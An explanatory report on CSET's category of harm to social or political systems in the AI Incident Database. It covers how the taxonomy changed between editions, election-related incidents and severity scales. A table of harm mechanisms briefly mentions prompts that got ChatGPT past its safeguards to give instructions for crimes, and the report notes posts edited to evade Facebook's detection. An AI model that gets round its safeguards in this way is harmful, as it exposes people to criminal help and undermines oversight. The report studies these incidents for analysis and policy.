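# Harm to social and political systems in CSET's AI incident taxonomy

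## What does "harm to social or political systems" mean in CSET's taxonomy?

"Harm to social or political systems" is a label from a scheme for classifying events in which artificial intelligence (AI) caused or nearly caused harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, introduced the label in 2021, when it sorted 100 cases from a public archive, the AI Incident Database (AIID), by type of harm. The second edition of the scheme, which CSET began to apply in June 2022, does not have this label, and what it covered is now spread across several other fields.

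### The database and its taxonomies

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and other organisations, opened the AIID to the public in November 2020. It was modelled on aviation's shared accident records, which help to prevent new accidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*. The Responsible AI Collaborative now maintains the archive. Anyone can submit a published report of an AI system behaving badly, usually a news article, and the Collaborative also searches for cases itself. Editors attach each report to an incident ID, the database's short account of one event, so an event with dozens of reports still counts once. By March 2026 the archive held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

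The AI Incident Database has a fairly low threshold for entry. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record public allegations without trying to settle whether each is true. That definition of an incident does not mention political systems, but Atherton and McGregor elsewhere list "institutional or political harm" among real-world harms and let editors name a public institution or a social system as the harmed party.

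The AIID depends on press reports, so any count of political harms drawn from it partly reflects what English-speaking journalists chose to cover. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) found that more than 99 percent of the database's reports were English-language articles, and they expected newsworthy harms to be overrepresented. The early data was also skewed because people at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of it, which helps to explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked so high among the companies named.

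A taxonomy lets analysts count the incidents in such an archive by type. Annotators answer a fixed set of questions about every incident, choosing from permitted answers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from taxonomies that classify what harm it did. CSET's taxonomy classifies harm, and its makers meant it to inform policymakers. The AIID hosts several taxonomies and endorses none of them as the correct one because, as McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, reasonable people will classify the same incident differently.

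### The first edition, 2021

McGregor announced CSET's taxonomy on 8 July 2021 as the database's first complete taxonomy. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET developed it with McGregor, Alex Friedland and Alexandru Muscă, and a changing group of Georgetown students filled in the annotations. At launch, it covered every incident in the archive. A hundred of the annotations remain available.

"Harm type" was one of nearly thirty fields in the taxonomy's first edition, which the AI Incident Database calls *CSETv0*. The database's CSETv0 page defines the field as the type or types of harm "caused or nearly caused by the incident". It lists five values with their incident counts: harm to social or political systems (19), psychological harm (18), harm to physical health or safety (17), harm to civil liberties (16) and financial harm (12). An incident could have several values, so the counts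 may overlap.

The label also covers incidents that "nearly caused" harm, so some of the 19 incidents with the label may be near misses. For others, the annotators may not have known whether harm occurred. In a separate field, they recorded that harm had occurred in 41 of the 100 incidents, that 15 were near misses, and that they could not tell in 44. The published totals do not break these figures down by harm type.

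The category was nonetheless prominent from the start. McGregor used it as one of three examples of what readers could look up with the new taxonomy. The AIID's early post on representation and imagination reported that harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties together made up more than half of all incidents, compared with 24 percent for physical health and safety. The post argued that laboratory tests and independent certification can address physical danger but not most of the other harms. Its percentages differ slightly from the current page, which lists physical harm at 17 of 100, and the post refers readers to updated classifications.

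It is harder to establish what the label meant. The CSETv0 page defines the field but not its individual values. If the student annotators worked from a codebook, it does not appear to be public. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief that used the taxonomy as a basis, warns in its summary of the "human, economic, and political costs" of accidents, which is no more specific. The label can naturally be read as covering election interference, disinformation and the erosion of institutions, but that is an interpretation, not CSET's wording.

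The page's closest thing to a definition of "harm to social or political systems" is in the field for overall severity, where CSET lists "social stability, the political system, or civil liberties" among the things an incident can damage. Civil liberties have their own harm type, so the label presumably concerned collective arrangements more than individual rights.

Annotators marked 72 of the 100 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as deliberate or expected, so at most four of the nineteen can have been judged deliberate or expected. This suggests that most of the first edition's political harms were not campaigns run with purpose-built AI. Some may still have involved manipulation by outsiders, because CSET judged intent from the standpoint of the people responsible for the system. If a propagandist exploited somebody else's recommendation algorithm, the incident could have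 been marked as an accident.

The AI Incident Database's (AIID's) *CSETv0* page covers the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, but its introduction describes "the second edition of the CSET incident taxonomy" and its rule that two CSET annotators classify every incident independently. The Japanese version of the page instead introduces Goals, Methods, and Failures, a taxonomy of technical causes. Neither introduction is evidence of how CSET coded the 19 incidents. For the first edition, the AIID's early post mentions several stages of review and audit to keep annotators consistent, but gives no further detail. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* no longer includes the first edition, although its page is still online.

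### How the second edition identifies a harm

CSET built the second edition of its taxonomy around an explicit definition of harm. It drew on its work on the first edition, including a year of annotating about 100 incidents, and on discussions with bodies such as the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hoffmann and Frase present both a general framework, which any organisation can adapt to its own data, and CSET's own adaptation for the AIID, which the database calls CSETv1.

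An AI harm, under this scheme, has four elements:

1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue that
3. has a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

If any element is missing, the incident may stay in the AI Incident Database (AIID), but CSET does not count it as AI harm. In the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in the information and communication sector met the definition.

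The entity is whoever or whatever suffers the harm. It can be a person, a group, a company, a piece of infrastructure, a government agency or the natural environment. For material harm, CSET requires a specific victim who could in principle be identified. For other harms, it accepts a characterizable group, one that an annotator can describe by a shared trait or experience. The examples in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the public list of the second edition's fields, include visitors to a park and Twitter users. The voters of a district would presumably qualify too. An electoral system fits less well, since CSET describes these groups as populations of people. The wording of the 2021 label made the system itself the victim, but an annotator using the second edition has to identify the people who were harmed.

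A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* uses a political example to show how potential harm becomes actual harm. In a 2018 video, a fake Barack Obama warned viewers about deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings of people saying or doing what they did not), which demonstrated a danger. Political disinformation made with AI later appeared in several countries.

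The AI need not be the only cause for the link to be direct, but Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 fails this test, because staff had neglected to set the brakes after a maintenance check and the train's AI had no part in the crash. Misuse passes the test, even if the system worked exactly as its developer intended. The question that annotators answered is worded a little more loosely than the report. They marked "yes" if the harm *may* not have occurred had the technology acted differently, and "maybe" if the link was unclear.

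CSET counts machine learning and other contemporary techniques as AI, but not statistical formulas, fixed rules or traditional automation. Fake accounts that use a simple script to repost a slogan would therefore fall outside the definition, even if they affected public debate.

### Tangible and intangible harm

CSET then divides harms into two kinds. Tangible harm is material, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, even when its causes and consequences are visible. Hoffmann and Frase separated the two because people agree far more readily about a broken arm than about distress or lost trust. An incident can involve both, and intangible harm can lead to tangible harm. If a false story set off a riot, the injuries would be tangible harm, while the misinformation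 would still be intangible.

Most of what people would call harm to a political system is intangible. In its general framework, CSET suggests five categories of intangible harm: detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringements of privacy. For the AIID, CSET cut the list to three harms of "special interest". It kept detrimental content and differential treatment, merged harm to democratic norms with violations of human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, and left out privacy. The second edition also has no category for psychological harm, the second most frequent type in the first edition.

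Hoffmann and Frase give three reasons for the choice. These harms occur fairly often in the AIID, both the AI community and policymakers care about them, and CSET judges them relatively easy to assess despite being intangible. The last reason seems to conflict with another finding in the same report, that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones. The two are compatible because it is usually easy to establish that a fake recording exists, and the field for detrimental content does not require annotators to make the harder judgement of whether the recording damaged anyone's trust in an election.

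CSET stopped distinguishing between events and issues for special interest intangible harms because the line between actual and potential harm was too blurred, and news reports seldom contained enough detail to draw it. The relevant question in the public list is whether there was a special interest intangible harm "or risk of harm". The second edition is no more precise on this point than the first, which used the wording "caused or nearly caused".

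### Where the label's content went

Hoffmann and Frase do not map the old label onto the new fields, so readers have to infer the correspondence from the definitions. Four of the new fields could cover parts of the old label.

| Field in the second edition | What it covers | One of the three special interest harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Detrimental content | Misinformation, deepfakes, identity misrepresentation, hate speech, extremist content, threats of violence, insults, scam emails, sexual abuse material, promotion of self-harm or eating disorders | Yes |
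| Rights and democratic norms | A violation of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms | Yes |
| Differential treatment | Different treatment because of a protected characteristic; CSET's list includes ideology | Yes |
| Access to services | An effect on people's access to critical or public services, with voting named beside health care, social services and transport | No |

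Disinformation now fits most obviously under detrimental content. CSET cautions that such content "in itself is often not harmful", though it can lead to injury, damage or loss. A "yes" in this field therefore shows that the content played a part in the incident, but not what its consequences were or what it was about. A deepfake of a candidate and a scam email get the same answer. CSET also asks whether the incident arose in the entertainment industry, which is relevant to satire. It included this question partly because audiences expect less truth from entertainment, which makes detrimental content less likely there, though still possible.

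The field that includes democratic norms is closest in meaning to the old label. But it covers four kinds of violation with a single question, so the answer does not show which one the annotator had in mind. An annotator could answer "yes" for both a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match and an attempt to subvert a vote. Researchers could separate civil liberties from social and political systems in the first edition, but they cannot do so from the second edition's summary answer.

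Obstacles to voting fall under access to services. CSET asked about access to services separately and did not count it as a special interest harm, so a "yes" to that question alone does not make an incident an AI harm. Political discrimination could fall under differential treatment based on ideology. Annotators were to mark this only when they had clear evidence, not just because they expected it. They recorded two such incidents, compared with 43 for race.

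To reach a final judgement from these fields, the annotator first decides whether a special interest harm, or a risk of one, was present, regardless of whether AI was involved. The annotator then answers the questions about the AI system, the direct link and the characterizable group, and finally decides whether an *AI* harm of this kind occurred. An incident can therefore involve a lot of political misinformation and still not count as an AI harm, for example because the link to the AI was too weak.

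CSET applied the second edition of its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work. Those incidents are about a fifth of the number in the AIID by March 2026, and Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that they are not a random sample. The annotation ended five months before the November 2024 US presidential election, so it leaves out the last months of that campaign and every election since. The taxonomy has outlasted the annotation, and ten of the thirteen harm categories in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, where a language model does the rating, derive from it.

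## Which incidents illustrate the category?

The AI Incident Database's (AIID's) summary of the first edition counts 19 incidents under "harm to social or political systems" but does not list them. The current incident pages don't identify them either; those for incidents 39 and 84 still carry some first-edition coding but not the harm type. Older copies of incident pages show the harm type for three of the 19: fake videos of Barack Obama (incident 39), Facebook's mislabelling of posts about a Nigerian protest (incident 82), and its failure to label false posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 US election (incident 84). There is no reason to think that these three are typical of the other 16.

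For the many election deepfakes that postdate CSET's coding, the only classification may be a machine's.

### Three incidents with the first-edition label

Incident 39 covers two projects. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington trained a neural network on 14 hours of Obama's weekly addresses. The network could match mouth shapes to a recording of his voice and produce a realistic video of him speaking. The other is the 2018 warning video, which the comedian Jordan Peele made with the program FakeApp and his own impression of Obama's voice.

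An older copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 39* lists harm to social or political systems as the only harm type. CSET's annotators marked the incident as a near miss and as "deliberate or expected". The second edition's annotators were stricter and answered "no" to the question about special interest intangible harm. In a note on the incident's Japanese-language page, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 39*, they accept that misinformation was "technically" involved, since Obama never said the words, but add that it caused no harm. Any feared political damage would have come from later forgeries.

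The Nigerian incident had identifiable victims. On 20 October 2020, the army confronted protesters from the #EndSARS movement, which opposed police brutality, at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos. Facebook and Instagram then marked images and videos of the event as false. Facebook admitted wrongly labelling posts that supported the protesters and apologised, according to Euronews' *Facebook admits to incorrectly labeling EndSARS content as misinformation* (2020). An older copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 82* shows that CSET's annotators, using the first edition of the taxonomy, recorded two types of harm, to social or political systems and to civil liberties.

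Facebook admitted that the labels were wrong, but it is unknown how much of the error was the AI's. The moderation system combined human moderators, outside fact-checkers and software that helped find posts similar to ones already judged false. It is also unknown how many people dismissed a true account of the shooting because of the warning.

In incident 84, Facebook made the opposite mistake and missed false posts. The campaign group Avaaz reviewed a set of them, most about Covid-19 or the US presidential election, and found that Facebook had failed to label 42 percent. A small edit, such as a new font, a different background or a tighter crop, was often enough to stop the software from recognising a claim that fact-checkers had already rejected. In MPR News' *Tiny changes let false claims about COVID-19, voting evade Facebook fact checks* (2020), Avaaz's Fadi Quran said the altered posts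 were "still going viral". Avaaz also reported 738 unlabelled posts to Facebook, and about six days later 93 percent of them were still online without a label, according to Avaaz's *Facebook fact check failure*.

An older copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 84* lists harm to social or political systems as the only harm type. The second edition's annotators agreed in this case that there was harm. On the current page, which has the same title, they recorded a special interest intangible harm but no tangible harm, and explained that the AI "failed to prevent the spread of misinformation". Avaaz had established that the posts stayed up. Its concern that they would mislead voters weeks before the election was reasonable, but its review did not measure what voters believed or how they voted.

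The label therefore applied both to a moderation system that suppressed true political information and to one that let false information through. The first edition's annotators apparently required only damage to public debate, not evidence that it changed a political outcome.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Harm types do not show how an incident came about, so in October 2025 Hoffmann proposed six "mechanisms of harm" after studying incidents that CSET had already annotated. Three are intentional and three are unintentional.

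| Mechanism | How the harm arises | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | 4chan users imitating celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice software |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker interferes with the system or gets around its safeguards | Prompts that made ChatGPT give instructions for crimes |
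| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or overrule its errors | Reviewers who accepted a voice-recognition system's implausible findings of cheating, which cost immigrants their UK visas |
| Integration harm | A system that works as intended has harmful side effects where it is used | Amazon's search ranking, which favoured products that spread vaccine misinformation |

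Hoffmann then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. The most common mechanism was AI failure, which occurred in 89 incidents. In 48 others, somebody had used AI to do harm, but there was too little information about the system to tell whether its developer had built it for that purpose or a user had misused it. An incident can have several mechanisms. Hoffmann also accepts that intent is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness falling between intentional and unintentional harm, and treats borderline incidents as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent.

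CSET has published a mechanism for only some of the incidents in this section, so the others are inferences from Hoffmann's definitions. By those definitions, incident 82 was an AI failure, perhaps along with a failure of human oversight. Incident 84 was also an AI failure, though the people who altered posts to evade detection were arguably attacking the system. The Obama videos do not fit any mechanism well, because their makers intended them as research and as a warning.

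### Recommendation: the Christchurch attacker and YouTube

In March 2019, a right-wing terrorist killed 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The AIID added the attack as incident 89 because of a government report about it. Editors summarised the report as finding that YouTube's recommendation algorithm had played an important role in the terrorist's radicalisation. The algorithm ranks videos for each user based on what that user and people with similar habits have watched.

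CSET did not label the incident as harm to a social system, although it is a natural candidate for that category. A French-language copy of the incident's page, the AI Incident Database's *Journal des citations pour l'incident 89*, gives the first-edition harm type as psychological harm. The annotators recorded deaths but rated the severity "moderate", a level defined by injuries rather than deaths. They may have been rating the algorithm's contribution rather than the attack itself. A later version of the page, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 89*, lists both CSET editions among the taxonomies applied but no longer shows a harm type, and its only second-edition entry is the incident's number.

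The page also has labels from an automated classifier that uses MIT's taxonomy of AI risks. The main label is "exposure to toxic content". By 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the classifier had added a second label for pollution of the information ecosystem and "loss of consensus reality". This is the incident's only label that refers to politics, and it fits badly. The database defines the category as personalised, AI-generated misinformation that weakens social cohesion and political processes, whereas YouTube's algorithm recommended videos that people had made.

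The attack and its death toll are not in dispute, but the algorithm's role is much less certain. The AIID's entry relies on a single Wired article, whose opening blames YouTube, Facebook and other platforms in general for helping to radicalise the attacker. New Zealand's royal commission recorded his statement that YouTube was a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him than extreme right-wing websites. This is evidence about what he watched, but it doesn't show how many of the videos the algorithm recommended or whether he would have found them anyway.

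If the algorithm did contribute, integration harm is the most plausible mechanism. The algorithm would have been working normally, finding more of what a user already watched, much like Amazon's algorithms in Hoffmann's example. The first edition's annotators seem to have seen it differently, since they called the incident an accident, a term CSET reserved for systems that act in unexpected ways.

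### Moderation: threats against election workers and lawmakers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2022, the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University tested whether Facebook, TikTok and YouTube would stop advertisements containing death threats against election workers. Some called for the workers to be lynched or executed. Facebook's largely automated moderation failed to detect three quarters of the advertisements, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 419*.

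The test is good evidence of a weakness in Facebook's moderation, and the mechanism is plainly AI failure, but the test does not show that anyone was threatened. The researchers wrote the advertisements themselves. Global Witness described them as "approved", while the AIID's summary goes further and says Facebook allowed them "to be published". The entry lists Facebook users as the harmed party and does not name any election worker who saw a threat. The fear was that real threats would get through the same way and drive people out of election work.

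CSET did not code this incident. The automated classifier labeled it "lack of capability or robustness", a category for technical shortcomings, so a search of the classifier's labels for political harms would miss it.

In a more recent case, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2026 that violent threats and harassment had increased after Meta, Facebook's parent company, scaled back its AI moderation. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects and classifies news stories automatically, lists the case as *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse Against U.S. Lawmakers* (2026). The monitor classed it as an AI incident, meaning actual harm, and its machine-written explanation treats the group's report as evidence that the rollback caused the increase.

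That conclusion needs more support than the timing, since abuse of politicians also rises and falls with political events. The explanation also leaves open whether enforcement weakened "by design or malfunction", and the mechanism of harm depends on which it was. A malfunction would be an AI failure. If Meta deliberately chose to remove less, the software did what the company wanted, and integration harm is the closest fit, though managers made the decisive choice.

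### Chatbots: Grok and the ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Soon afterwards Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, told users that the deadline for getting on the ballot had already passed in nine states. This claim was false, and it implied that Kamala Harris could not replace Biden in those states. In August the chief election officials of five states wrote to Musk to demand a correction. X then began directing people who asked Grok about elections to Vote.gov, a government website.

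Nobody seriously disputes that Grok gave the false answer. The officials also wrote that screenshots had spread to other platforms and reached millions of people, and that X had taken more than a week to correct the error. But that reach doesn't show that anyone was misled, and Harris appeared on the ballot in all nine states. The officials were more broadly concerned that voters would rely on a chatbot to learn how and when to vote, where a wrong answer could make them lose their vote.

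The AIID lists the case as incident 760, which neither CSET edition covers. The mechanism is AI failure because xAI did not intend the answer and users did not need to trick the chatbot into giving it.

### Synthetic media in campaigns

AIID incident 544 covers the Turkish presidential election of 2023. Its title refers to the "alleged use of purportedly AI-generated and manipulated media", and this caution is justified. At a rally, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a video in which a commander of the PKK, a banned Kurdish militant group, seemed to support Erdoğan's opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Fact-checkers showed that the video combined unrelated footage, which requires only ordinary editing. Another candidate, Muharrem İnce, withdrew three days before the vote and alleged that a sexual video attributed to him was a deepfake.

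Hoffmann cites incident 544 to show how hard it is to tell misuse from harm by design when outsiders cannot identify the underlying model. This is CSET's own judgement about the mechanism. The incident has 22 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Democratic integrity*, but they did not reveal which systems were involved. The incident is too recent for the first edition, and it is unclear whether the second edition's annotators coded it.

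CSET was more definite about incident 903, in which a deepfake pornographic video allegedly targeted Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, before the May 2022 election. Hoffmann lists it with other sexual deepfakes under harm by design because the apps behind such images exist to make them. The immediate victim in such a case is an individual, but this one is also political because Hunter was standing for election.

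In Incident 884, the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise allegedly used AI to make and spread deepfakes and other disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools*. The US Treasury sanctioned the centre on 31 December 2024, accusing it of working with Russian military intelligence and of running generative AI tools on its own server, which meant it did not depend on foreign hosting companies that might block it. Sanctions carry more weight than a press allegation, but they are a government's accusation, not a court's finding, and they do not show that the material changed any votes.

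The case came too late for CSET's annotators to classify. The harm was clearly intentional, but the mechanism is as hard to determine as in the Turkish case. It was misuse if the centre ran general-purpose models built by others, or harm by design if the centre developed tools specifically for disinformation.

The mechanism is easier to identify when the developer discloses the abuse. In February 2026, OpenAI revealed that Chinese officials had used ChatGPT to document and support campaigns of intimidation and disinformation abroad. According to the OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), the Chinese officials impersonated US officials to threaten dissidents, fabricated death notices and tried to smear Japan's prime minister. This was misuse in Hoffmann's sense because the users intended harm and OpenAI did not.

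The OECD's monitor classified the case by machine, and its summary reports "real-world harm". Threatening a dissident is harmful even if the dissident doesn't give in. The attempt to smear the prime minister is different because it may have persuaded nobody. OpenAI could see what the officials asked its chatbot to do, but it could not tell from its own records how the Japanese public responded.

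## Why is this harm hard to code?

In January 2024, a recorded phone call that imitated President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The case is unusually well documented because investigators found out who ordered, made and sent the recording, but several of CSET's questions about it still have no firm answer.

### The New Hampshire robocall

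The robocalls went out on Sunday 21 January, two days before the New Hampshire primary. A deepfake of President Biden's voice used one of his favourite phrases, "what a bunch of malarkey", and claimed that Democrats' votes would matter more in November. The caller ID falsely pointed to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Robocall Targets New Hampshire Voters, Raising Election Security Fears* (2024) reports that the calls targeted up to 25,000 voters. The state's attorney general quickly called them an apparently illegal attempt to disrupt the primary (Swenson and Weissert, *What a bunch of malarkey*, 2024).

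Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted that he commissioned the call. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 628*, he hired a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, to create the audio, and a Texas company, Life Corporation, distributed it. Phillips distanced himself from the affair.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The OECD's *Political Consultant Fined for AI-Generated Biden Robocalls* (2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, fined him $6 million, and that the stated purpose of the calls was to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The criminal case went to trial in June 2025, and the jury acquitted Kramer on all counts.

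Before Kramer's acquittal, the OECD monitor's machine-written explanation in *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls impersonating Biden to suppress voters* (2025) stated that the trial and charges "confirm the harm has occurred". Neither the charges nor the acquittal can establish whether his call harmed voters, because the jury had to decide only whether he was guilty of particular crimes.

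### The case under CSET's questions

The AI Incident Database classifies the robocall under the MIT taxonomy and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, but not under either edition of CSET's. The answers below are therefore illustrative, not CSET's own coding.

| Question in the second edition | Illustrative answer | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the incident involve an AI system? | Yes | Firm |
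| Did it involve detrimental content? | Yes | Firm |
| Did it violate rights or democratic norms? | Probably | Depends on whether an attempt is enough |
| Did it affect access to voting? | Unclear | Depends on what "access" means |
| Was the technology directly linked to the harm? | Yes for the deception, maybe for lost votes | Depends on which harm the annotator means |
| Did a characterizable group experience the harm? | Yes | Firm for people who received the call |

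The first two answers need little interpretation. Carpenter used AI to imitate the voice. The AIID lists the system's developer as unknown, but that doesn't affect the answer. The recording misrepresented who was speaking and misinformed voters, and CSET names both as detrimental content.

The question about democratic norms is harder. If the norm is that nobody should deceive voters to keep them from the polls, Kramer broke it as soon as the calls went out, even if every recipient voted anyway. If the norm is that everyone entitled to vote should be able to do so freely, an annotator might want evidence that somebody stayed home. CSET's public list of fields allows both readings, though its annotation guide has fuller definitions. The first reading seems better, because under the second, whether Kramer violated the norm could depend on how well election officials limited the damage.

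CSET asks only whether the incident had an impact on "access", so the answer for voting depends on whether deception counts as a barrier. A strict annotator would answer "no", since the polling stations were open and the call did not give a false date or address. Another could answer "yes", since anyone who believed that voting in January would waste a vote needed in November had in effect been persuaded not to use a public service.

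Showing a direct link between the AI and the harm is a more general problem. The AI produced the false voice, so it is clearly linked to the deception, though an annotator could object that Kramer might have hired an impressionist instead, as the makers of the 2018 Obama video did. To link the AI to lost votes, the annotator would need to know how many recipients would have voted without the message. Turnout records can't settle this because they show who voted, but not why others stayed at home.

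Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, argue that such a counterfactual question may be impossible to answer, not just unanswered in news reports. They expect some uncertainty to remain even if the law requires companies to report incidents. A company's logs won't show what voters would otherwise have done.

### When the victim is an electorate

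The people who received the robocall easily qualify as a characterizable group. The AI Incident Database lists four harmed parties: New Hampshire voters, Sullivan, Biden and "Democratic integrity". The last is not a group of people, so it does not qualify by itself.

An annotator could record every voter in the state as harmed, since interference in an election arguably wrongs all of them, including those who never got the call. But then the group would no longer separate the people the incident harmed from those it did not, which was the reason for asking about a group. The OECD's monitor avoids this difficulty because "public interest" is one of its harm types. Its entry *AI-Generated Biden Robocalls Lead to Voter Suppression Charges* (2024) lists both that type and "human or fundamental rights".

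Paeth and colleagues discuss incident 348, in which YouTube's algorithm allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the 2020 US result than to people who did not. It is unclear whether the recommendations harmed any particular viewer, but they could have harmed society if polarised political debate is itself a harm. The AIID includes such incidents, though its editors regard them as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

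Some societal harms have identifiable victims. Paeth and colleagues contrast the YouTube case with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal. An annotator can code that incident from the families' losses without first deciding how it affected Dutch democracy.

### Near misses and disagreement

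For tangible harm, CSET separates near misses from other harm issues. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, that is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the failure is still a harm issue because it could injure someone another time.

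The robocall was an event if it kept even one voter at home, a near miss if the recipients realised just in time that it was fake, and an issue if it only showed what a more convincing campaign might achieve. Witnesses can usually say which of these happened when a car is involved, but they can't for the robocall. CSET stopped asking annotators to choose in cases like this. As a result, a failed attempt at voter suppression and a successful one can get the same code.

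Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm, though Hoffmann and Frase don't say how much more often. Annotators identified death most consistently. As an example of a dispute over intangible harm, Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club's automatic camera that kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered distress.

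CSET tried to reduce the disagreement by having colleagues review the annotators' work, revising its definitions, and adding questions about the setting of an incident to direct attention to the essential details. Paeth and colleagues report that this helped but that some variation remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experience. Political harm seems especially prone to this variation, since people who agree on the facts of an election can still disagree about which tactics are legitimate.

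### One robocall, two severity scales

Coders also have to judge how severe the harm is. The first edition had a single severity scale for all types of harm, which the AI Incident Database still publishes. MIT FutureTech, a research group, later asked experts to estimate how much harm 24 AI risks would cause between 2025 and 2030. The experts used a scale with a separate column for democratic norms. This scale drew on the work of CSET and of Simon Mylius, who built the AI Incident Tracker's classification tool.

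| Level | First edition, as applied to politics | Later scale, democratic norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: minor inconvenience, easily remedied | Negligible: no impact, or minor violations |
| 2 | Minor: limited damage to the political system | Minor: election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 | Moderate: a material effect on political interests | Substantial: systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions |
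| 4 | Severe: significant disruption on at least a regional or national scale | Severe: breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5 | Critical: serious disruption on a national or global scale | Catastrophic: global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The first edition also counts harm that nearly occurred, at every level from "minor" upwards, so the robocall could be coded at several levels. New Hampshire's secretary of state said on the day of the primary that the call was unlikely to affect the result, which supports "minor". An annotator who thinks it came close to keeping many people at home could choose "moderate". An annotator could even argue for "severe", because a state primary is a regional event and nearly disrupting it is enough. "Moderate" is probably the best fit, but the choice depends mostly on an estimate of what might have happened.

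On the later scale, the robocall is election interference, so it belongs at level 2. Prosecutors called it voter suppression, but level 3 requires "systematic" suppression, and one batch of calls before one primary is hardly systematic. The scale also has to cover the collapse of democracy worldwide, which makes the label "minor" less dismissive than it may sound.

The two scales use some of the same words for very different levels of harm. In the first edition, an incident could be "severe" if it significantly disrupted a regional election. On the later scale, "severe" harm to democratic norms means an authoritarian takeover. If a researcher combined the two sets of ratings by name, political harm would appear to have become milder, even though only the definitions had changed.

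The later scale is also less exact about democracy than about most other harms. It measures financial loss in dollars and, at the higher levels, physical harm in deaths. Its civil rights column refers to thousands of people affected. The column for democratic norms contains no numbers, so it sets no threshold for how many voters a campaign must reach before misinformation is "widespread".

The tracker may not use exactly this wording, but its scale is at least closely related to the one in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Both have five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic" and are based on CSET's work. The tracker also has a newer category for "epistemic harm", which may divide political incidents even further, since a false message to voters could plausibly count as harm to knowledge, to democratic norms or to both.

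### A language model as annotator

The tracker's language model can cover the whole database, unlike CSET's annotators. Mylius (2025) explained in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tool originally sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms in each category and classified the type and cause of the risk. For the second, it rated the severity of those harms.

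The second request contained only structured information about the harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the news reports contributed to errors. This keeps a journalist's alarm from influencing the rating, but it makes the rating depend on the model's own summary. For the robocall, "election interference" and "voter suppression" are both reasonable summaries, but they correspond to different levels of the scale. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader can see which description it relied on.

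Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off. Errors were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, and harm to democratic norms is clearly qualitative. On a five-level scale, one point separates interfering in an election from systematically suppressing votes.

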